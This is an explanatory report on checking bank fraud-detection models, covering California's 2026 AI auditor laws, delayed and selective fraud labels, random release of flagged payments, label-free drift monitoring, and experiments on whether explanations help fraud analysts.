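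California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws on 9 September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, is quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* as saying, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Neither law obliges a company to get an audit, despite that headline, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* makes clear.

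SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "Independent Verification Organization", for auditors who can show the state that they have the right expertise. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI model, an audit under this law is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it, which gives companies some reason to pay for one.

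AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so the rule could apply to an auditor hired by a bank. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and their reports must describe the limits of the audit. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the version that passed stops them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor might still be lenient with a company she hopes to join.

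Newsom has since ordered officials to move faster. The registry was due by January 2029. Mondaq gives two conflicting dates for it under his order, 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. He also asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside the companies that develop the most advanced models.

| Law | What it does | Does it reach an ordinary bank's fraud model or chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 26 and 72 | Requires logging and monitoring of high-risk systems | Normally no, but it will reach benefit-fraud models |
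| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly independent audit | No, only the developers of the largest models |
| California SB 813 | Lets auditors seek official recognition | Only if the bank chooses to commission such an audit |
| California AB 1405 | Makes auditors register and stay independent | Only through an auditor whom the bank hires |

California also requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots under SB 1119, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A bank's customer-service chatbot is unlikely to count as a companion chatbot.

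So none of these laws requires an ordinary bank to hire an outside auditor for its fraud model or chatbot. In the United States, a bank's regulator is the independent examiner most likely to see its system, and the regulator's staff have legal power to inspect the bank's records.

### Secrecy and access in confidence

Operators have good reasons to keep outsiders away from some of this material. Chatbot logs contain details of customers' debts and illnesses. A vendor may have spent years developing a model that a competitor would like to copy. Fraudsters would pay to learn a bank's blocking rules. An audit also takes staff away from fighting fraud.

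Most of these objections are to publication, and they are weaker against an examiner who must keep what she sees secret. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. They argue that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The Illinois bill similarly lets a developer make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes.

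Technical measures can also protect customers' privacy. In one scheme that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors write tests using mock versions of the model and data, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. For example, an auditor could write a program that counts wrongly flagged payments in each region. The bank would run it on the real log and give her only the totals. She would need some way to confirm that the bank had used the whole log, perhaps by supervising the run.

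A vendor could also let auditors analyse a model's internals through a remote connection without copying it. But some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the model, and Casper and colleagues say that designing a connection both flexible and secure is an unsolved problem. Restricting auditors to queries wouldn't fully remove this risk. Zweers and colleagues cite research in which people copied models by sending queries and recording the answers.

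Secrecy also gives simple rules limited protection, because thieves can experiment. If a bank blocked every payment above a fixed amount somewhere between €1 and €1,000, a thief could find the limit to within €2 in nine attempts by halving the range each time, though he might lose some stolen cards in the process. A model that combines many inputs is harder to work out, so the bank loses more if someone leaks it. But the bank's investigators and engineers already know how it works, so telling one more person, an examiner with a legal duty of secrecy, adds little risk.

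Confidentiality does not reduce the cost of an audit. Full access can make an audit cheaper because the auditor doesn't have to rebuild the developer's tools, and SB 813 is meant to avoid duplication by letting companies reuse earlier audits that meet similar requirements. But keeping auditors on site is expensive, and a small bank could reasonably start with its logs and a set of queries, then pay for more only if it found something troubling.

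A customer who loses her card to a fraud-detection decision still can't see what the auditor saw, so she has to take the auditor's word that the system is sound. The Illinois bill gives outsiders some help in judging that word. It requires developers to explain what kind of information they removed from a published report and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and to keep the original in case the dispute continues.

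## Can a fraud model's errors be counted when the truth arrives late or never?

To judge a fraud model by its results, a bank needs to know which decisions were wrong. It learns this within hours for some payments, after months for others, and never for the rest. The payments with known outcomes are not a random sample, because the model's own decisions help determine which payments anyone checks. The errors the bank can count may therefore not be representative of all the model's errors.

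### Where labels come from

Investigators supply the quickest labels for payments the model has flagged. Customers supply more when they notice payments they didn't make. A customer's report may lead to a chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank through the card network. Card networks generally allow about 120 days for a chargeback.

Published figures for the delay differ widely. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* measured a system whose operator had blocked most defrauded cards within ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 30 to 180 days, counting disputes, chargebacks and investigations, but offers no measurements. The type of company may explain part of the difference. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and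 related issues* (2022), a bank usually has up-to-date labels by night, while other companies may wait longer. An online shop, for example, may not hear of a fraud until the chargeback arrives.

A bank can sometimes learn sooner whether a payment was fraudulent by looking at later payments on the same card. More than 90% of the accounts in *The Importance of Future Information* had at least one more payment within a day. Some defrauded cards had three or more before anyone noticed the fraud, which gives a second model more data to use.

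Labels can also be wrong. Some customers rarely check their statements, so the frauds they miss enter the data as genuine payments. Others mistakenly dispute purchases they made themselves, or do so deliberately to get their money back. A scam victim who still believes the scammer may tell the investigator that the payment is legitimate.

Unreported fraud makes a model look better than it is. The earlier model flags 800 of 1,000 fraudulent payments, so its recall is 80%. If customers never report half of the 200 it misses, the bank will count only 900 frauds and calculate recall as 89%.

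### When waiting is enough

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an error rate based on the labels received so far may be biased if the model's decision or the true answer affects when a label arrives, or whether it arrives at all. If neither does, the error rate is only out of date.

Fraud detection doesn't meet this condition, because flagged payments get their labels sooner than unflagged ones. Suppose investigators confirm the 800 flagged frauds on the first day, customers gradually report 160 of the 200 frauds the model missed, and nobody ever notices the other 40.

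| Days since the payments | Missed frauds reported so far | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 98% |
| 10 | 120 | 87% |
| 60 | 160 | 83% |
| Truth | 200 | 80% |

The bank should compare recall for different months at the same age, for instance each after ten days. Otherwise, a manager who compared this week's recall with last month's would think the model had improved.

The bank can also extrapolate. If 75% of eventual customer reports usually arrive by day ten, it can divide the 120 by 0.75 and expect 160 in total. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this outcome-maturity modelling and warns that it fails if people start reporting faster or more slowly. Reporting could slow, for example, if thieves switched from large purchases to small monthly charges, which victims would take longer to notice. The estimate also leaves out the 40 frauds that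 nobody reports.

### Labels that depend on the decision

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues describe the deeper difficulty using bail decisions. A judge who releases a defendant finds out whether he returns to court, but if she jails him, nobody learns whether he would have returned. Researchers therefore can't simply count her mistakes and compare them with an algorithm's.

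When a bank blocks a payment outright, no money leaves the account, so the customer has nothing to dispute and the bank never receives a chargeback confirming that the payment was fraudulent. Investigators can ask customers about blocked payments, but they only have time to contact a few.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied two sources of fraud labels. Investigators' labels come quickly but cover only payments that the model had already scored as risky, while customers' labels cover far more payments but come later. The researchers got more precise alerts by training a separate model on each kind of label and combining the scores than by pooling the labels. They developed this approach in a 2018 paper, using a stream of more than 75 million payments.

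*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same design, with an adjustable weight between the two models. This helps a bank train its model, but investigators' labels still provide little information about payments they never check. Suppose a new scam produces payments that score 0.2. No investigator checks them and many victims don't notice, so most enter the data as genuine. The next version of the model may learn that such payments are safe.

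Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that uses differences in how lenient reviewers are. Suppose a bank assigns held payments to its reviewers at random, and the most lenient reviewer releases 900 of her 1,000. The bank will eventually have labels for those 900. To estimate how a model would do if it released only 700 of the 1,000, an analyst sorts the 900 by the model's score, removes the 200 riskiest and counts the frauds among the remaining 700.

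The method assumes that the model would also have held most of the 100 payments the reviewer held, and it can't test a policy more lenient than hers. If software makes all the decisions, the bank has no lenient reviewer to learn from and has to let some payments through on purpose.

### Releasing a few flagged payments at random

Suppose a model flags 5,000 payments in a month. The bank's software picks 100 of them at random, lets them through, and waits for the labels. If 14 prove fraudulent, the bank estimates the model's precision at 14%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 22%, so between 400 and 1,100 of the 5,000 flagged payments were probably fraudulent. Halving the interval takes about four times as many releases. With 400 releases and 56 frauds, it would run from about 11% to 18%.

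This estimate doesn't depend on how the model works or on whether its scores are accurate. It also stays valid when fraudsters change tactics, because it uses the outcomes of payments from that same month. However, it does require a random sample. If an investigator removes the most suspicious payments from the 100, the precision estimate will be too low. It will also be too low if customers fail to report some frauds.

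If almost none of the released payments that scored just above the threshold turn out to be fraudulent, the bank can raise the threshold and stop bothering those customers. The released payments also give the next model some labels that the current model's decisions did not select.

Random release costs money. If the average fraud is €200, the 14 frauds cost €2,800, and the victims have to spend time sorting out their accounts. But 86 honest customers make purchases that the bank would have blocked.

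A bank can reduce the loss by giving riskier or larger payments a smaller chance of release. Michael Manapat of the payment company Stripe described a version of this in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. The analyst then has to weight the results. If the bank releases one in 50 small flagged payments and one in 500 large ones, each small payment in the sample stands for 50 and each large one for 500. If the 5,000 flagged payments include 1,000 large ones, the bank will release about two of those, and a single fraud between them would add 500 to its estimate of the total. The bank loses less money this way, but its estimate is much less precise, and it learns nothing about large payments if it never releases any.

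Some operators will still refuse. They would have to approve payments that their own models flag as suspicious, and they might have to explain that to a victim, a journalist or a supervisor. In some scams the customer authorises the payment herself and may not get her money back, so the experiment would put her savings at risk. Releasing a payment that staff suspect of money laundering could also break the law. A fraud department judged by its losses has little reason to volunteer, even if the bank would benefit overall.

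A safer option for banks that can reach their customers is to hold the payments and phone a random sample of 100 customers. But some won't answer. If 70 answer and 10 of them report fraud, precision could be anywhere from 10%, if the other 30 payments were all legitimate, to 40%, if they were all fraudulent. Released payments usually get a label without a phone call.

Neither approach reveals how much fraud the model misses. In the earlier example of a million payments, about 994,000 were unflagged, and 200 of those were fraudulent, or roughly one in 5,000. An investigator who checked 1,000 of them at random would most likely find no fraud. Checking more of the payments that scored just below the threshold, and weighting the results, is more efficient, but it works badly for a new scam whose payments get very low scores. A bank can therefore measure precision fairly well if it is willing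 to pay for the investigations, but to measure recall it has to rely mainly on customers noticing fraud.

### Estimating errors from the scores

The bank could avoid both the wait and the cost if the model's scores already contained the answer. Suppose a model flags three payments with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and each score is an accurate probability of fraud. The bank should expect 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 frauds among the three, so the expected precision is 0.6. In general,

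expected precision = (sum of flagged payments' scores) / (number of flagged payments),

expected recall = (sum of flagged payments' scores) / (sum of all payments' scores).

NannyML, a company that makes open-source monitoring software, calls its version confidence-based performance estimation. A bank can compute the estimate for every payment the same evening, without phoning anyone.

The scores have to match real fraud rates, but many fraud models' scores don't. Frauds are so rare that engineers often give them extra weight in training. Solozobov trained a model for *Evidence Sufficiency* on data in which 2.5% of payments were fraudulent, giving fraudulent and legitimate payments equal total weight. A payment with an average 2.5% risk would then score about 0.5. A bank with such a model has to use labels from past payments to rescale the scores before averaging them.

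Concept drift is a worse problem because scores that are right when the bank checks them can be wrong a month later. This can happen, for example, if thieves switch methods and honest customers start making the kinds of payments thieves used to make.

| Flagged payment | Score | Real fraud rate before | Real fraud rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
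| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Real precision has halved, but the estimate is still 0.6 because the model computes its scores from the inputs, which have not changed. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) expresses this problem in symbols. A model trained on data up to time *t* learns *p*ₜ(fraud | *x*), the probability of fraud given the inputs *x*. If the true probability changes to *p*ₜ₊₁(fraud | *x*), the model keeps using the old one.

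Recall estimates can be even less accurate. If thieves carry out 100 fraudulent payments that the model scores at 0.01 each, those payments add only one expected fraud to the total, so the bank's estimate of recall hardly changes while its losses grow. This could happen with scams in which the customer authenticates the payment herself, because the payment comes from her usual phone and passes every check.

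This method works best when customers' behaviour changes but the fraud risk of each kind of behaviour doesn't. During the holidays, for instance, customers may make more large purchases, each about as risky as before. The model's scores remain accurate, so the estimate correctly reflects the new mix of purchases.

### Looking for change without labels

Other methods test only whether the inputs have changed, without estimating the error rate. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at American Express, presents a test designed to handle very large datasets quickly and keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

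The test uses three sets of payments: the model's training data, a later reference set from a period without drift, and the recent payments that the bank wants to check. The software splits each set into the same number of batches. For each training batch, it measures the distance to the matching reference batch and to the matching recent batch, where a larger distance means the data look less alike. If nothing has changed, the two distances should be equal on average. A paired *t*-test, a standard test for differences between matched measurements, then checks whether the gap is larger than chance would explain.

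Splitting the data into batches greatly reduces computation, because the number of steps many distance measures need grows at least as fast as the square of the number of payments compared. The usual alternative, a permutation test, measures the distance on the full sets, then repeats the calculation many times on shuffled data. With a limit of about 100 million steps and 100 input features, the batched version of one distance measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, could use 10,000 cases per set, while the permutation test could use only 100.

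Tan and colleagues simulated each condition 100 times with artificial data from bell-shaped distributions. With no drift, the batched tests raised false alarms in 3% to 6% of runs, close to the intended 5%. When they shifted the average of every feature by 0.04 standard deviations, the batched test that used the maximum mean discrepancy as its distance missed the change in 1% of runs, and the permutation test missed it in 84%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which simply compares one feature at a time, missed none, even when the shift was only 0.01. But it did badly when the features became slightly correlated without changing individually, missing 91% of the weakest such changes. The batched test with a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, missed 5% of them.

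An operator therefore has to guess what sort of change to look for, or combine several tests. Tan and colleagues trained small models to combine them, using past cases where the operator already knew whether drift had occurred. The best combination was right in 71% of runs, compared with 57.5% for the best single test. These figures are hard to interpret because 12 of the 13 conditions contained drift, so a program that always raised an alarm would have scored 92%. The best combination also had a higher false alarm rate than the best single test, 9% compared with 4%.

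The experiments used no real payments, so they don't show how the test would perform on weekends and holidays or when data feeds break. Tan and colleagues also state that no test without labels can detect a change in how the inputs relate to fraud if the inputs themselves stay the same.

Fraud is so rare that even an obvious change in fraudsters' behaviour barely alters the model's inputs overall. If 200 fraudulent payments in a million switch from foreign merchants to domestic ones, the share of payments going to foreign merchants falls by 0.02 percentage points, less than it would change over a normal weekend.

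### Two experiments with delayed labels

Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested label-free monitoring in two preprints in April 2026. *Evidence Sufficiency* uses 590,540 online payments from the public IEEE-CIS dataset, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The payments cover 182 days, which he divided into six 30-day windows. He trained a simple model on the first window and applied three kinds of monitor to the other five. The monitors tracked the model's scores, uncertainty and 52 input features, partly with the population stability index.

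He then made three altered versions of the data. In the first, he added random noise to three features. In the second, he added noise and changed some of the labels. In the third, he left the features alone and relabelled more and more frauds as genuine, until 0.2% of payments in the final window were labelled fraudulent.

To summarise the results, Solozobov computed a score between 0 and 1 for how well the available evidence supports continued use of the model:

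*S* = *A* × (0.2*C* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*R* + 0.2*P*).

*C* is the share of decisions that have labels, *F* falls as the latest labels age, *R* reflects the model's reliability, and *P* measures how closely recent payments resemble earlier ones. *A* lowers the total if *C* or *R* is too small. He calculated *S* once from the monitors alone and once with the true labels, which an operator would not yet have.

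| Change to the data | Windows in which the monitors reacted | Final *S* from monitors | Final *S* with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Noise in features | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Noise and changed labels | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Changed labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

In the last row, the monitors gave the same reading as with unaltered data, while the score calculated with labels fell almost to zero. The monitors' reading could not have changed, because they don't use labels and Solozobov altered only the labels. The experiment illustrates the mathematical limit, but it doesn't show how often real fraudsters change tactics without leaving a trace in the inputs.

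The two perfect results are also weaker than they look. Solozobov counted a detection when *S* fell more than 0.05 below its value for an unaltered copy of the same payments, and no bank has such a copy. The noise was severe too, and pushed the measure of feature drift to about 13 times his limit.

*Evidence Sufficiency* also simulates how *S* falls while a bank waits for labels. Without drift, *S* drops below 0.5, which Solozobov treats as insufficient, after about 32 days, and reaches 0.418 by day 60. With changed labels, it is 0.242 by day 60. But he chose the weights and the rate at which evidence ages, and the model was already poor, so a bank shouldn't treat these figures as a deadline for getting new labels.

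The other paper, *Label-Free Detection*, repeats the experiment on 1,370,742 loans that the US company Lending Club made from 2008 to 2018. Here the label is whether the borrower defaulted. Solozobov trained a model on the 2008 loans and monitored it for ten years without retraining. Again, changing only the labels had no effect on any monitor.

Unlike the fraud data, this dataset contains a great deal of natural change. Even when Solozobov had altered nothing, the monitors reached "critical", their highest alarm level, in 2011 and stayed there through 2018. From 2012 on, all four monitors had already triggered, so the noise he added made no difference to the overall alarm. The individual readings still differed, but again he could see that only by comparing them with the unaltered data. He compared the monitors' readings, not the model's errors, so the results don't show whether the alarms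 were justified.

Few banks would leave a model alone for ten years, and Solozobov calls the design a stress test. Still, an alarm that stays on for eight years is of little use to an investigator. Both papers recommend regular checks against real labels. To get those labels, the bank must still wait, phone customers or release payments.

Both papers also suggest comparing several models. If two models trained on different data used to agree about a kind of payment and now disagree, the meaning of that payment may have changed. A bank that already runs a challenger model could watch for such disagreements at little extra cost, though it would miss any errors the models share. Solozobov did not test this idea in either paper.

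### What practitioners monitor

Few published monitoring methods address concept drift directly. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026), a review of academic and web sources, screened more than 6,800 items and kept 94. Of these, 37 were academic publications and 57 were "gray literature", mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Only two of the 94 describe monitoring for concept drift, the fewest for any property in the review. Changes in input features were among the most commonly monitored properties, probably because an operator can measure them immediately.

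Fifteen sources reported missing or late labels as a problem, and eight offered ways to address it, such as substitute measures of performance. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of those substitutes as an open problem. They also list the fact that retraining a model or acting on its alerts changes the data that the monitors receive, which the experiments above don't cover.

The review counts publications and products, so its two sources on concept drift, out of 94, don't show that only 2% of operators watch for it. Of the 94, 38 deal only with generative AI, where there is often no single right answer for the inputs to predict. Many of the others cover monitoring of predictive performance, and an operator that monitors it will eventually notice the damage from concept drift once the labels arrive, even if it doesn't use the term.

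More worryingly, the review found that only nine of the 78 sources that present a method or tool report an evaluation in live use. Another 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and 45 include no formal evaluation. Most of those 45 are vendors' websites. One vendor cites the ten billion model outputs it has monitored, a figure that reflects sales rather than how many faults its product found.

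### Results that would settle the question

A bank could settle much of this by publishing what happened to the flagged payments it released at random. Each month it would report how many payments the model flagged, how many of those it released, how many of the released payments proved fraudulent, and how long it waited for the labels. It would list these figures beside the precision calculated from investigators' alerts, the precision estimated from scores, and any alarms from label-free monitors.

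The figures would need to cover a period in which fraudsters changed their methods, because all the approaches should do reasonably well in quiet months. If the estimates from scores stayed within the margin of error of the random releases, banks could rely on them between releases. They couldn't if the scores still gave an estimated precision of 60% when the precision measured from the releases had fallen to 30%. A hundred releases a month would be enough to detect a drop of that size. To measure a precision of 14% to within two percentage points, a bank would need more than 1,100 releases.

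To measure missed fraud, the bank would have to contact a large sample of customers whose payments it had not flagged and go through their statements with them. Even one such study would show what share of fraud goes unreported, and other banks could use that share to correct their own recall figures.

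## Do explanations help people check a fraud decision?

A bank that waits months for reliable labels may hope that its investigators can catch the model's mistakes case by case if each flag comes with an explanation. This works only if the explanation correctly describes how the model reached its score and the investigator decides better with it than without it. An explanation could be accurate and still not help, for instance if it lists inputs that the investigator had already noticed.

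### Different methods, different reasons

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared three explanation methods on the same payments at an online retailer. SHAP computes Shapley values. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a payment, scores them with the fraud model, and fits a simple model to the results. TreeInterpreter follows the payment through the fraud model's decision trees and records how each branch changes the score. Each method picked the six most important of 111 inputs for every payment.

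On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six chosen inputs, LIME and SHAP shared 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%, or fewer than two inputs. Two random choices of six inputs would overlap by about 5%, so all three pairs overlapped more than they would by chance. But an investigator using LIME's list would often check different details from a colleague using TreeInterpreter's.

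In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participating data scientists said they encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. That would make the explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

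Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they may measure different things. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing input. One version substitutes zero, another draws values from other payments, and a third draws them mainly from payments that are otherwise similar. If a model uses whether the device is new but ignores whether the merchant is foreign, the third version can still give credit to a foreign merchant, because foreign merchants and new devices tend to occur together. No version did best on every technical test.

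A bank with eight defensible explanations could pick the least embarrassing one. Dylan Slack and colleagues also showed that a dishonest operator can manipulate explanations.

### Explanations after the data change

A more direct check is to change the inputs that an explanation names and see how far the score moves. Ozechi (2026) did this in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* with the IEEE-CIS payments that Solozobov also used. He trained a model on the earliest 60% of the data and applied it unchanged to four later periods of 59,054 payments each.

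The model was an isolation forest, which doesn't learn from fraud labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to payments that end up alone after few splits. The ExIFFI method uses those splits to calculate how much each of the 376 inputs contributed to a score. To measure fidelity, meaning how well the explanation matches the model, Ozechi replaced the five inputs ExIFFI ranked most important with typical values from the training data and recorded how much the score changed. Replacing only the top-ranked input changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing a random one, so the explanations did contain real information.

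| Measure for the unchanged model | First period | Last period |
|---|---|---|
| F1, which combines precision and recall | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Average change in score when the top five inputs are replaced | 3.49% | 3.17% |
| Share of total importance held by the top five inputs | 18% | 17% |

Detection and fidelity declined together, with F1 falling by about a quarter and fidelity by 9%. Detection worsened most between the second and third periods, while fidelity fell by a similar small amount from each period to the next. Ozechi concludes that operators should monitor fidelity separately, but his data don't include a case where detection held up and the explanations failed. An operator with the labels needed to calculate F1 would have had plenty of warning from that score.

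His warning about stability has better support. The ranking of the inputs changed little from one period to the next, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, so a bank that checked only whether the same inputs kept appearing would have missed much of the decline in fidelity.

Ozechi also tested whether old explanations still work after retraining. The inputs named in the original model's explanations moved the retrained models' scores only 72% to 77% as much as the inputs named in the retrained models' own explanations. A bank that retrains its model every night should therefore keep the old versions, so that if a customer disputes last month's decision, it can explain that decision with the version that made it.

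These results come from one dataset, one explanation method and a rather weak detector. Ozechi tested the data for concept drift and found none, so the study doesn't show what happens to explanations when fraudsters change their methods. In the third row of the table, the top five inputs held less than a fifth of the total importance, so a short list of reasons sent to customers could leave out most of what influenced a decision.

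### Three analysts at an online retailer

Jesus and colleagues also tested whether explanations improve decisions. The retailer's model automatically approved low-risk payments and declined high-risk ones, and human analysts reviewed most of the uncertain cases. Three professional analysts judged 1,300 such payments, half of them fraudulent. They first saw only the payment details, then the model's score as well, and finally the score with six inputs chosen by one of the three methods.

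| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Recall | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The analysts were most accurate without the model's help. With the model's score, they worked faster but were right only about half the time. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was small enough that it could be due to chance.

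### The redesigned experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, but made it more like the analysts' real job. They used 500 payments in each condition and kept the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two placebo conditions, one that showed randomly chosen inputs as the "explanation" and another that showed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

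They also measured mistakes in money. With the values they chose, their measure, percent dollar regret, is

(0.8 × honest payments declined + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all honest payments),

where each term is a total in dollars. Declining an honest $100 payment costs $80, because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, which includes penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Some of these values are estimates based on what the analysts told the researchers. Amarasinghe and colleagues published the final version of the study in 2024.

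| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Recall | Seconds per payment | Passed to a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
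| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

This time the score helped, raising accuracy by almost six percentage points and cutting the average time by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from analysts referring fewer payments to senior colleagues, since the researchers counted each referral as ten minutes. Regret hardly changed because the score mainly stopped analysts from declining honest payments, a mistake that costs less than approving fraudulent ones.

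Explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random inputs, shown as a placebo, did about as well as real explanations. The analysts rated the placebo information as much poorer, but their decisions were no worse by the retailer's measure. They felt surer with real explanations, and were certain of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

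Recall fell by around ten points when analysts saw explanations. Only about 75 of the 500 payments in each condition were fraudulent, so chance could easily produce such a gap, but the explanations could also have caused analysts to miss more fraud.

### Why the redesign changed the conclusion

When fraud is rare, a bad policy can have high accuracy. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 50% of the time in the first experiment and 85% in the second, which is better than the real analysts did in any condition. But if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, approving everything would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, a larger loss than in any condition in the table.

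Analysts who are used to seeing mostly honest payments will approve most of what they see. Half the payments in the first experiment's artificial sample were fraudulent, so this normally sensible habit may also have hurt their results. The placebo conditions added a check that the first experiment lacked. If LIME had outperformed the score alone, it would still have had to outperform a list of random inputs before anyone could credit the content of its explanations.

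The two experiments' results on explanations are closer than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier team attributed a significant gain to explanations. The results differ more clearly on the score, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The redesign changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the difference.

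Both experiments had only three analysts, who went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. In the second experiment, they saw SHAP's explanations first and the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. One analyst reported giving up on explanations that didn't make sense and becoming much faster. Another double-checked them, which takes time that an analyst on a normal shift might not have.

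### Results from 2026

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a larger trial with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 case reviews, using real card fraud data and four public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health. Each participant saw some cases with an explanation and some without, in random order.

None of the eight versions of Shapley values reliably improved accuracy. For three of them, the odds that a participant reported greater confidence rose by 49% to 58%. Participants tended to report lower confidence when explanations concentrated on a few inputs, although designers usually assume such explanations are easier to use.

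The trial doesn't rule out an effect of explanations on accuracy. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the estimate for the version with the best accuracy result would be compatible with accuracy anywhere from about 77% to 87%. All three experiments involved researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. A vendor would presumably prefer to find that explanations work, which makes the disappointing results more credible, but trials by outsiders would still be useful.

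Research on other tasks has found similar results. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People did better with a model's advice and an explanation than with no help, but explanations added little beyond the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

One exception is an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed it and found that explanations reliably improved people's decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. The improvement may therefore not have come from what the explanations showed about the model. The paper suggests first testing what people can do without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. Lists of inputs do little for fraud analysts,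 perhaps because the analysts can already see the payment details.

Written reasons might work better than lists. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A language model wrote a short explanation of each alert for a team of three analysts, who said this made alerts easier to sort. In one month, over 89% of alerts were worthwhile, compared with 61% under the old rules. But the bank had also changed its detection method, and better detection could account for the whole improvement.

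### When reviewers accept the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. For example, an investigator with a long queue might see a score of 0.93 and a plausible list of reasons, and mark the payment as fraud without checking further. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) describes over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable result of making decisions under pressure. Ugale argues that government agencies should test both the accuracy of a fraud model and how their examiners use it.

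Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a warning sign of automation bias, but it isn't direct evidence. To measure the bias directly, researchers have to count how often people follow the model when it is wrong. In the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts felt surer with explanations but still referred about as many payments to senior colleagues. Analysts can also be sceptical of a model. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that crime analysts frequently cross-checked a model's suggestions with traditional methods.

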